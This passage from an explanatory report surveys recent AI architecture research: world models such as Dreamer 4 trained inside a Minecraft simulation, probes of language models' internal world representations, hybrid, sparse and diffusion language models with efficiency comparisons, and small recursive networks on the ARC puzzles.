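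World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's start-up, criticises both Genie 3 and its own interactive video generator for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. In September the company introduced a model that works with three-dimensional shapes as well as text, images and video. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs or generate up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path. The intended uses include visual effects and simulated copies of real places for training robots.

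Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term "world model" is too loose, and its uses do vary widely. V-JEPA 2 predicts vectors that people can't view as images, while Genie 3 generates scenery. Scientific American also applies the term to the continuously updated 3D map that augmented-reality glasses need to keep virtual objects in place. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". An agent needs a world model in a narrower sense, one that predicts the effects of actions well enough to help it choose between them.

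### Training an agent inside a model of Minecraft

Dreamer 4 has this property to a useful degree, at least in Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent's goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions, and it trained without interacting with the real game.

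1. One network learns to compress each video frame into vectors from which it can rebuild the picture.
2. A transformer learns to predict the next frame's vectors from the earlier frames and the player's actions. This is the world model.
3. The researchers extend the transformer to predict the player's actions as well, and whether the player will complete a task. It can now imitate people and score its own progress.
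4. The agent then practises inside the model. It starts from a recorded situation and chooses actions, the model predicts what follows, and reinforcement learning improves the agent's choices.

An agent trained this way might learn to exploit the world model's mistakes, so Hafner and colleagues penalised it for straying too far from human play. They also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, because training it on selected successes would have made its predictions too optimistic.

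They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new Minecraft worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. The strongest rival that learned only by imitation, which the team built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. An older OpenAI agent, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, made sticks in 53% and rarely got further.

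Finding a diamond in seven games out of a thousand is unreliable, but no earlier agent had done it without practising in the game. Dreamer 3, the previous version, needed that practice to find diamonds. Learning without contact with the real environment would be more valuable for robots than for game-playing agents, because a half-trained robot can break things.

The agent also relied on a fixed list of prompts for most of its long-range plan. The prompts led it through the intermediate steps, while its training favored near-term rewards. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.997, so at 20 steps per second, a reward about 12 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one.

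People can also play inside the world model. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks there, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model takes only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Is it wasteful to predict pixels?

The clearest evidence for LeCun's view of pixels is planning time. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose a movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this as a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2-AC also compared ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that JEPA for still images also took much less computation to train than masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden pixels.

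Generating pictures can be fast, however. Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames per second on a single high-end chip, partly because it refines each frame in only four rounds. Some of Cosmos's slowness therefore comes from its design. Cosmos's poor results with robots are also weak evidence against predicting pixels in general, because Assran and colleagues adapted the model themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

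A model can also learn useful knowledge by reconstructing images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested Dreamer 3 while preventing either rewards or image reconstruction from shaping its internal representation, and found that the agent depended mainly on reconstruction. Dreamer 4 combines the two approaches by predicting compressed vectors that are trained to preserve the image.

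The evidence supports a weaker version of LeCun's premise, that a model saves a lot of computation by not predicting pixels. It doesn't show that a model that does predict pixels will fail to learn how the world works. To settle how much the choice matters, someone would have to train two models of the same size on the same video, one to predict pixels and one to predict representations, and have both control the same robot.

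### Is text too thin a record?

Dreamer 4 provides good evidence that video contains much of what an agent needs. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. On a scale where 0% is the prediction quality of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all 2,541 hours of them, a model trained with 100 hours scored 85% to 100%, depending on the measure. What the model learned about actions also largely carried over to two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without actions.

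The comparison with a child is less convincing. A child awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours by age four. V-JEPA 2's training collection contains nearly sixty times as many hours of video, and the system still failed to grasp a cup in a third of its attempts. A child also touches and moves things, and may learn more from each hour, so the amount of visual data can't explain the whole difference.

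Text may also teach a model more about the world than LeCun argues. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that a language model "already has a very good world model", although nobody quite understands how it works. In her view, these models instead lack the ability to keep updating their understanding as events unfold.

The best-known evidence for her view comes from Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8 × 8 board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves. The model learned to predict legal moves without seeing a board or being given the rules. A single move can flip several discs, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds which square.

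The researchers then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to identify the state of each square from the language model's internal vectors, and it largely succeeded. When they altered the vectors to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board. The model therefore used this internal board to make its predictions.

Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used about 133,000 championship games and 24 million artificial ones and again concluded that language models learn the structure of the game instead of memorising sequences.

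*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), a study of taxi routes, suggests the opposite. Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them. Some routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after random changes to the streets' lengths, and some wandered at random. The researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on the turn-by-turn directions, and the models learned to predict valid turns almost perfectly.

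The researchers then tested whether the models tracked their position. If two routes end at the same crossing, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different crossings, it should identify a continuation that is possible from only one of them. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, it looked little like Manhattan. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same data to study whether predicting several tokens at once makes the internal map more coherent.

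The two findings are compatible because next-token prediction encourages a model to represent the world only as far as doing so improves its predictions. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the exact state of the board, but a model trained on taxi routes can probably predict most turns from local patterns without a correct map of the whole city. Language models can therefore learn real structure from text alone, but accurate answers don't prove that they have.

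Training on video does not guarantee coherence either, as Dreamer 4's changing inventory and Genie 3's fragile cities show. The premise that text leaves out much about the world is most convincing for fast physical skills. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had also learned from images, was slow and clumsy at these.

### What AMI Labs has to show

According to DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese news page about LeCun, his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from backers including Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, to pursue his approach. Transformer reported that the company had no plans to generate revenue.

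There is little to judge LeCun's bet on world models by so far. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle in late May that gave theoretical support for JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. RoboJEPA, the largest JEPA predictor to date, came from Meta, which LeCun has left.

In September Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta and is now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that such companies keep quiet so that competitors can't copy them or get to market first.

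Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did after GPT-2, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Hardly any such video exists online, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

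## Hybrid and diffusion language models

World models learn from a different kind of data, but most of them, including V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, still use transformers. Other developers still train models on language but change the network. Most of these developers want to reduce the computation that attention requires, which makes long texts slow and expensive to process.

### Why attention is expensive

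An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, it compares t's query with the keys of all the tokens up to t, and takes a weighted average of their values:

o_t = Σ w_ts v_s, where the weight w_ts is proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Attention over a text of N tokens needs about N²/2 comparisons, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work. Each layer runs attention in several parallel "heads". With H heads, this takes about 2HdN² operations per layer, where d is the length of the query and key vectors (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*).

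M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 62 layers with 48 query heads each and uses 9.8 billion parameters per token (*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026)). If each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, attention takes 4 × 48 × 128 × 62, or about 1.5 million, operations per earlier token to generate each new one. Using the parameters adds about 20 billion operations, regardless of text length. Attention takes more operations than everything else once the text passes about 13,000 tokens, and about 15 times as many at M2's limit of 192,000 tokens.

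The model also has to keep the keys and values of all past tokens in memory, in what developers call the KV cache. Many models save space by letting several query heads share one key-value head. For a model with 60 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

60 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

The cache for a million tokens then takes up about 246 GB, and every user needs a separate cache. If only a quarter of the layers used attention, each one would shrink to about 61 GB.

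### A memory of fixed size

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, replace the growing cache with a state of fixed size, a table of numbers that the layer revises at each token. In Mamba-2, the update rule is

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

and the layer reads from the state with the query, o_t = S_tᵀ q_t. The factor α_t, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state survives, and β_t controls how strongly the layer writes the new pair of key and value. The network computes both from the current token. With keys and values of 128 numbers, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million.

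All the pairs share the same space, so they can interfere with each other. Suppose the values are single numbers, and the layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 8 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with no forgetting. The state becomes 5 × (1, 0) + 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9.8, 6.4). Looking up the first key now returns 9.8 instead of 5, because the two keys overlap. Perpendicular keys would not interfere, but vectors of 128 numbers allow only 128 mutually perpendicular directions. A state-space model can therefore keep the gist of a long document and still lose a phone number in it. Attention stores every pair separately and can give nearly all its weight to the right one.

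Some newer designs reduce this interference, but don't remove it, by using a "delta rule", which writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. In the example, the state returns 3 for the second key before the update and the new value is 8, so the layer adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (8, 4). The second key now correctly returns 8, but the first also returns 8 instead of 5.

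Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, also gives each row of the state its own rate of forgetting. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with other fixed-size memories in tiny two-layer networks. The tasks were to repeat a random sequence backwards, recall which value went with which key, and track 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate on all three. Mamba-2 failed all of them, though a full-size model has many more layers.

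### Mixing the two kinds of layer

A hybrid model uses layers that need less compute for most of the network and keeps a few full attention layers for exact recall. Kimi Linear repeats a pattern of three Kimi Delta Attention layers and one full attention layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses attention more sparingly. Its 8-billion-parameter version has 52 layers, of which 24 are Mamba-2, 24 are feed-forward and 4 are attention.

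Moonshot and NVIDIA each trained an attention-only model for comparison. Moonshot's two models each have 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes NVIDIA's two models, which were both trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. The table gives scores after pretraining.

| Test | Moonshot, full attention | Moonshot, hybrid | NVIDIA, full attention | NVIDIA, hybrid |
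|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 47.2% | 51.0% | 41.4% | 44.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.6% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% | 83.9% | 89.0% | 87.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7% | 54.7% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 64.6% | 67.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 78.1% | 78.6% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

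The hybrids did about as well as the transformers, and perhaps slightly better. Across the 15 tests NVIDIA reports, its hybrid averaged 64.0% and its transformer 63.7%, though the transformer scored higher on all four mathematics tests. Both hybrids beat their transformers by a few points on MMLU-Pro, which has enough questions that the gap is more than sampling noise. But each developer trained each model only once, so the gap could still come from random variation between training runs.

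Exact recall from long texts is the harder test for a hybrid. At 128,000 tokens, Moonshot's hybrid, Kimi Linear, scored 84.3% on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, and its transformer scored 81.3%. On MRCR, where the model has to pick out one of several similar passages in a long conversation, the hybrid scored 29.6% and the transformer 22.6%. The transformer was slightly ahead on two other long-text tests, LongBench v2 and Frames, so the claim in the paper's summary that the hybrid won on every task is wrong. The choice of linear-attention layer evidently matters, since a second hybrid with an older type averaged 51.2% on the long-text tests, below the transformer's 52.2% and Kimi Linear's 54.5%.

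Moonshot also varied the ratio of linear-attention to full-attention layers in a smaller model. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with full attention alone and 5.65 with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, a difference of about 0.02 in loss. With fifteen linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, it rose to 5.82. The full-attention layers are therefore necessary, but a model seems to need surprisingly few of them.

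The savings are much larger than the differences in quality. Kimi Linear's cache is up to 75% smaller, and the model generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens, partly because a server with smaller caches can handle more requests at once. *Kimi Linear* reports that the model reads prompts 2.9 times as fast at a million tokens but gains almost no speed at 4,000 to 16,000. NVIDIA did not report the speed of its matched transformer, but with a prompt of about 65,000 tokens, its hybrid ran 1.8 times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and 3 times as fast as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

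NVIDIA's later hybrids are also fast, although the comparisons are less controlled. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports 3.3 times the throughput of a similar-sized Qwen model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter hybrid that is about as accurate as two rivals, with up to 2.2 times the throughput of one and up to 7.5 times that of the other. The rivals were trained on different data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the hybrid design.

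The largest hybrids are now nearly as big as the largest language models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by Raschka, describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that using full attention in about one layer in four has become the most common choice among hybrids. Moonshot's product site (Kimi, 2026) reports that K3 turns training compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but attributes the gain to several changes together, including new data. It also reports that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

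### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax built a large hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, before most of its competitors did, then used full attention in every layer of M2. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the company's reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main problem was that benchmarks failed to measure some losses in quality. MiniMax's hybrid models matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and MATH, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. MiniMax devised a new test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but could not be sure that the test would predict the performance of still larger models or that the hybrid had no other hidden weaknesses.

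The other reason was software. In theory, a fixed-size memory needs less compute than attention after a few thousand tokens, but it is more sensitive to rounding errors when developers store numbers with fewer bits. MiniMax also lacked good ways to reuse the memory when many requests begin with the same text, or to combine it with speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens and checks them together.

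MiniMax published numbers for a different kind of hybrid, in which some layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) treats sliding windows and fixed-size states as the two common ways to make attention more efficient.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
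| RULER, finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating into a rare language from a textbook | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |

MMLU scores did not reveal the damage, which supports Sun's complaint about benchmarks. But the experiment does not contradict Kimi Linear, because MiniMax converted these hybrids from a model already trained with full attention, while Moonshot trained its hybrid from the start. Sun thinks that early pretraining determines which heads retrieve distant information and that later training can hardly change this. MiniMax has not published scores for the weakness in its earlier hybrid, so outsiders can't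 tell how large it was or whether Kimi Delta Attention would have avoided it.

Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid model can come close to the frontier at full scale. However, Moonshot did not train a 2.8-trillion-parameter version with full attention for comparison, so the hybrid design may have caused the kind of hidden loss in performance that worried MiniMax.

### Reading selectively and compressing the past

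MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. Its M3 model, from June 2026, uses sparse attention. In the layer Lai and colleagues describe, each token attends to a small selection of earlier tokens.

1. The layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small scoring network compares the current token with every earlier token, and gives each block the score of its best token.
3. The layer selects 16 blocks, always including the current one.
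4. Ordinary attention runs on the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

At a million tokens, the main attention calculation covers about 0.2% of the text. The scoring work still grows with the square of the length, but it is so small that the total attention work per token falls by a factor of 28.4. Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens and found that sparse attention performed about as well as full attention. With sparse attention, the model read a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

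The saving in M3 itself is of the same order. MiniMax reports that at a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation. Only 3 of its 60 layers still use full attention, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Unlike a Mamba layer, a sparse layer keeps all the old keys and values, so it can still retrieve any detail that the scoring network finds, but it doesn't save memory.

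DeepSeek V4 saves both by compressing the cache. Its layers alternate between two methods. One merges every 4 tokens into one entry and selects the most relevant entries, much as M3 selects blocks. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, since a million-token text has only about 7,800 of them. Both methods keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving over full attention is larger. V4's cache is about 2% the size of a conventional cache with 8 key-value heads, so the 246 GB cache in the earlier example would shrink to about 5 GB.

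Compression may hurt performance on very long texts. In a test with eight similar passages hidden in a long text, V4-Pro's score stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but dropped to 0.59 at a million. DeepSeek did not publish an uncompressed version's score, which might have dropped as well.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, combines these methods. It keeps K3's 69 layers with a fixed-size state but switches the other 24 to sparse attention, so each token attends to at most 2,048 positions in those layers.

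### Filling in many tokens at once

Hybrids still generate one token at a time, whereas a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several each round. Most diffusion models are also transformers, but each token can attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it.

To train one, the program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a text with probability t. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and the loss is

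L = −average of (1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of hidden tokens when t is small. To write 64 tokens, the model might start with 64 blanks, predict all of them, keep the 4 predictions with the highest probability and then predict the remaining 60 again. At 4 tokens per round, it finishes in 16 rounds, while an ordinary model needs 64 steps. Each round involves more arithmetic, but chips that generate one token at a time are idle for much of their time while data arrives from memory, so the extra arithmetic adds little time.

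The model picks the tokens within a round independently, so they may not fit together. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely and the model fills in both words at once, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Using more rounds reduces these errors but slows generation.

LLaDA, a diffusion language model that researchers in China released in 2025, showed that the method works at a useful size. It has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, and scored about the same on MMLU as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. When asked for the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, LLaDA was right about 45% of the time and GPT-4o 34%. GPT-4o did better when asked for the line after, at 83% to LLaDA's 50% or so. Unlike ordinary models, which learn mainly to continue text forwards, LLaDA learned to predict in both directions.

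Commercial developers were more interested in speed. Mercury Coder, from the US start-up Inception, generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in 2025, with quality similar to that of other small, fast coding models. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion reached 1,479 tokens per second, not counting a delay of 0.84 seconds before it started. Google compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its cheapest ordinary model at the time. Gemini Diffusion scored slightly higher on the coding test LiveCodeBench (30.9% to 28.5%) but much lower on graduate-level science (40.4% to 56.5%).

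The successors are larger and can reason at length. LLaDA2.0, from the end of 2025, has 100 billion parameters, and its developers at Ant Group converted it from an ordinary language model instead of training it from scratch. LLaDA2.1 followed in February 2026. It can correct tokens it has already written, and it reached 892 tokens per second on a coding test. In the same month, Inception released Mercury 2, a reasoning model that generates about 1,000 tokens per second. Inception compared it with other fast, cheap models, not with the most capable ones.

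### Lower cost or new abilities

None of the matched comparisons shows a hybrid doing a useful task that a transformer can't. The scores differ by a few points in either direction, while speed and memory use differ several-fold. Sun says that "the race for efficient attention is a race to save compute". LLaDA's skill with poems is the best candidate for a new ability, but LLaDA is a transformer. Its advantage comes from being trained to predict in both directions, and a developer could probably get some of the same advantage by training an ordinary model on reversed text.

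Lower cost can still make a system more capable. If software can check the answers, making six attempts for the price of one raises a 10% success rate to 47%. Cheaper generation also lets a developer run more practice attempts during reinforcement learning on the same budget. And if storing context takes little enough memory, an agent on a long task can keep all its tool results instead of dropping or shortening the older ones.

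Hybrid models save little compute on short questions. They save more on long tasks, but they must also be able to retrieve the information they have stored. More efficient attention complements scaling more than it competes with it, because developers can use the saved compute for larger models, longer reasoning or more training.

The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI had hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, "to study new architectures for AI models", and suggested that he might be looking beyond the transformer. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, reported on 18 June 2026 that Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, had announced the hire himself on social media. His post did not mention what he would work on.

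In a welcome message quoted in Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), OpenAI's Mark Chen described Noam Shazeer as head of architecture research, which fits Transformer's report. Chen said nothing about replacing the transformer. He praised Shazeer's past work on transformers, mixture of experts and efficient decoding, and the last two get more out of a transformer for the same money.

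## Small recursive networks on the ARC puzzles

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, said its new architecture, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), had beaten much larger language models on the ARC puzzles, a well-known reasoning test. HRM has about 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then analyzed the system to find out why it worked.

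### What an ARC puzzle looks like

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second (*ARC-AGI-2* (2025)). The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this made-up example, digits stand for colours and 0 for black.

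```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 2 0    0 2 0      4 0 0    4 0 0      0 0 6    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 2 0      0 0 7 →  4 0 7      0 3 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 5    0 2 5      0 0 0    4 0 7      0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Every coloured cell extends down to the bottom edge, so the answer is 0 0 6, 0 3 6, 0 3 6. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right.

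The puzzles require little knowledge beyond counting, basic geometry and the idea of an object, so memorized facts help little. According to the survey paper *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average online worker solves 77% of the public test puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but uses harder rules. A puzzle may combine several rules or make one depend on context. In a harder version of the example, a key in one corner might show which colours extend downwards and which upwards. Even so, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each puzzle.

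### Two modules that revise an answer

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a design inspired by the brain, where some regions work faster than others. HRM has a fast module and a slow module. Each is a four-layer transformer that keeps updating its own state, which is a set of vectors.

1. An input layer converts the puzzle grid into vectors, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the grid and the slow module's state: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x).
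3. The slow module updates its state once: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).
4. After the model repeats steps 2 and 3, an output layer converts z_H into a complete answer grid. Another output estimates whether to stop.
5. If the model continues, it keeps both states and begins another round at step 2, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

The two modules have four layers each. One round runs a module six times, so 16 rounds are equivalent to 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers. During training, after every round, the program compares its answer grid with the correct one and adjusts the parameters.

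Wang and colleagues trained the model on 960 puzzles, including the 400 they would test it on. From those 400 they used only the worked examples, which the contest rules allow, and withheld the test answers. They also made about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time the model solves the altered copies, a program reverses the alterations in its answers, and the two most common answers become the model's two attempts.

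### What ARC Prize measured

Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, using puzzles that are not online. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second to be meaningful progress.

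The drop from 40% to 32% is weak evidence of overfitting. The hidden set had only 100 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, and ARC Prize had never matched its difficulty to that of the public set. But the drop does undermine the comparison with o3-mini, whose score on ARC Prize's leaderboard was measured on hidden puzzles. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored slightly lower than o3-mini.

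ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles, where it reported a score of 41% for the full system.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A plain transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Training uses one round instead of eight | About half the score |
| Training uses only the 400 puzzles in the test | 31% |
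| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle | Within 4% of the best result |

The hierarchy that gives the model its name therefore contributed little. The remaining gap between HRM and the plain transformer may even overstate the hierarchy's value, because HRM used more compute and ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer.

The repeated rounds mattered far more, with a second round raising the score by 13 points. Most of the benefit came during training, where the extra rounds seem to have produced a better network. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

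Training on the test puzzles' own examples mattered most. HRM receives one grid and the puzzle's identification number, without the examples, so during training it has to learn which rule belongs to which number. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. ARC Prize compares the process to writing a small program for each puzzle and storing it in the network's parameters.

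### A smaller network with a higher score

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), built at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, has a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer, y, and some working notes, z:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The same network does both jobs, and whether x is present determines which one it does. The table shows scores on the public puzzles for the small networks and published scores for the language models.

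| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no repeated rounds | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not disclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) beat several large language models on the ARC puzzles, though Grok 4 already scored well above it. ARC Prize trained its own copy of TRM, which scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

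On a set of very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 87.4% after training on 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies. HRM solved 55.0%, and the language models that Wang and colleagues had tested solved none. But the version of TRM that scored 87.4% had no attention layers, and it scored 0% on mazes. Each TRM and HRM network was trained for one kind of puzzle.

Enlarging the network from two layers to four, with fewer repetitions to keep the total depth similar, lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, because a larger network can memorise a small training set more easily. Developers of language models avoid the problem by adding text, but there are only about a thousand ARC puzzles.

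### How much the recursion contributes

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined ARC Prize's copy of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The model scored 40% when its answers were chosen by a vote across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and 29.25% when it attempted each puzzle once. It reached 38.25% after the first recursion step, and further steps raised this to only 40.5%.

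Replacing the puzzles' identification numbers with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero. This follows from the design, because without the number the network has a test grid and no examples. A person given only the test grid in the made-up puzzle above could not solve it either.

Recursion at test time helps more with Sudoku than with ARC. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a variant with up to 16 rounds. It solved 85.1% of the hard Sudokus with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arises because an ARC solution usually takes only a few transformations, whereas a hard Sudoku takes a long search.

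The variant also does without TRM's separate answer and notes. It has one state, s, which it updates as a moving average:

s ← (1 − a)s + a·f(s + x)

(The formula leaves out a step that rescales s.) The rate a varies across the state. Parts where a is near 1 hold the latest result, while parts where a is near 0 change slowly, and the network takes its answer only from the slow parts. This design scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues also cite scores of 53.8% and 16.0% for *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which loops a plain transformer but uses twice as many layers and twice as much training.

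An even simpler system casts doubt on whether recursion is necessary. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM and TRM, it trains on the test puzzles' examples and learns a separate vector for each puzzle. These shared features probably explain more of HRM and TRM's success than their refinement rounds do, though refinement is evidently one good way to train a small network on very little data.

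### Beyond puzzles

Wang and colleagues presented HRM as a step towards "general-purpose reasoning systems". The published tests of HRM, TRM and Glass and colleagues' variant cover only ARC, Sudoku, mazes and other pencil puzzles, and the trained networks can't do anything else.

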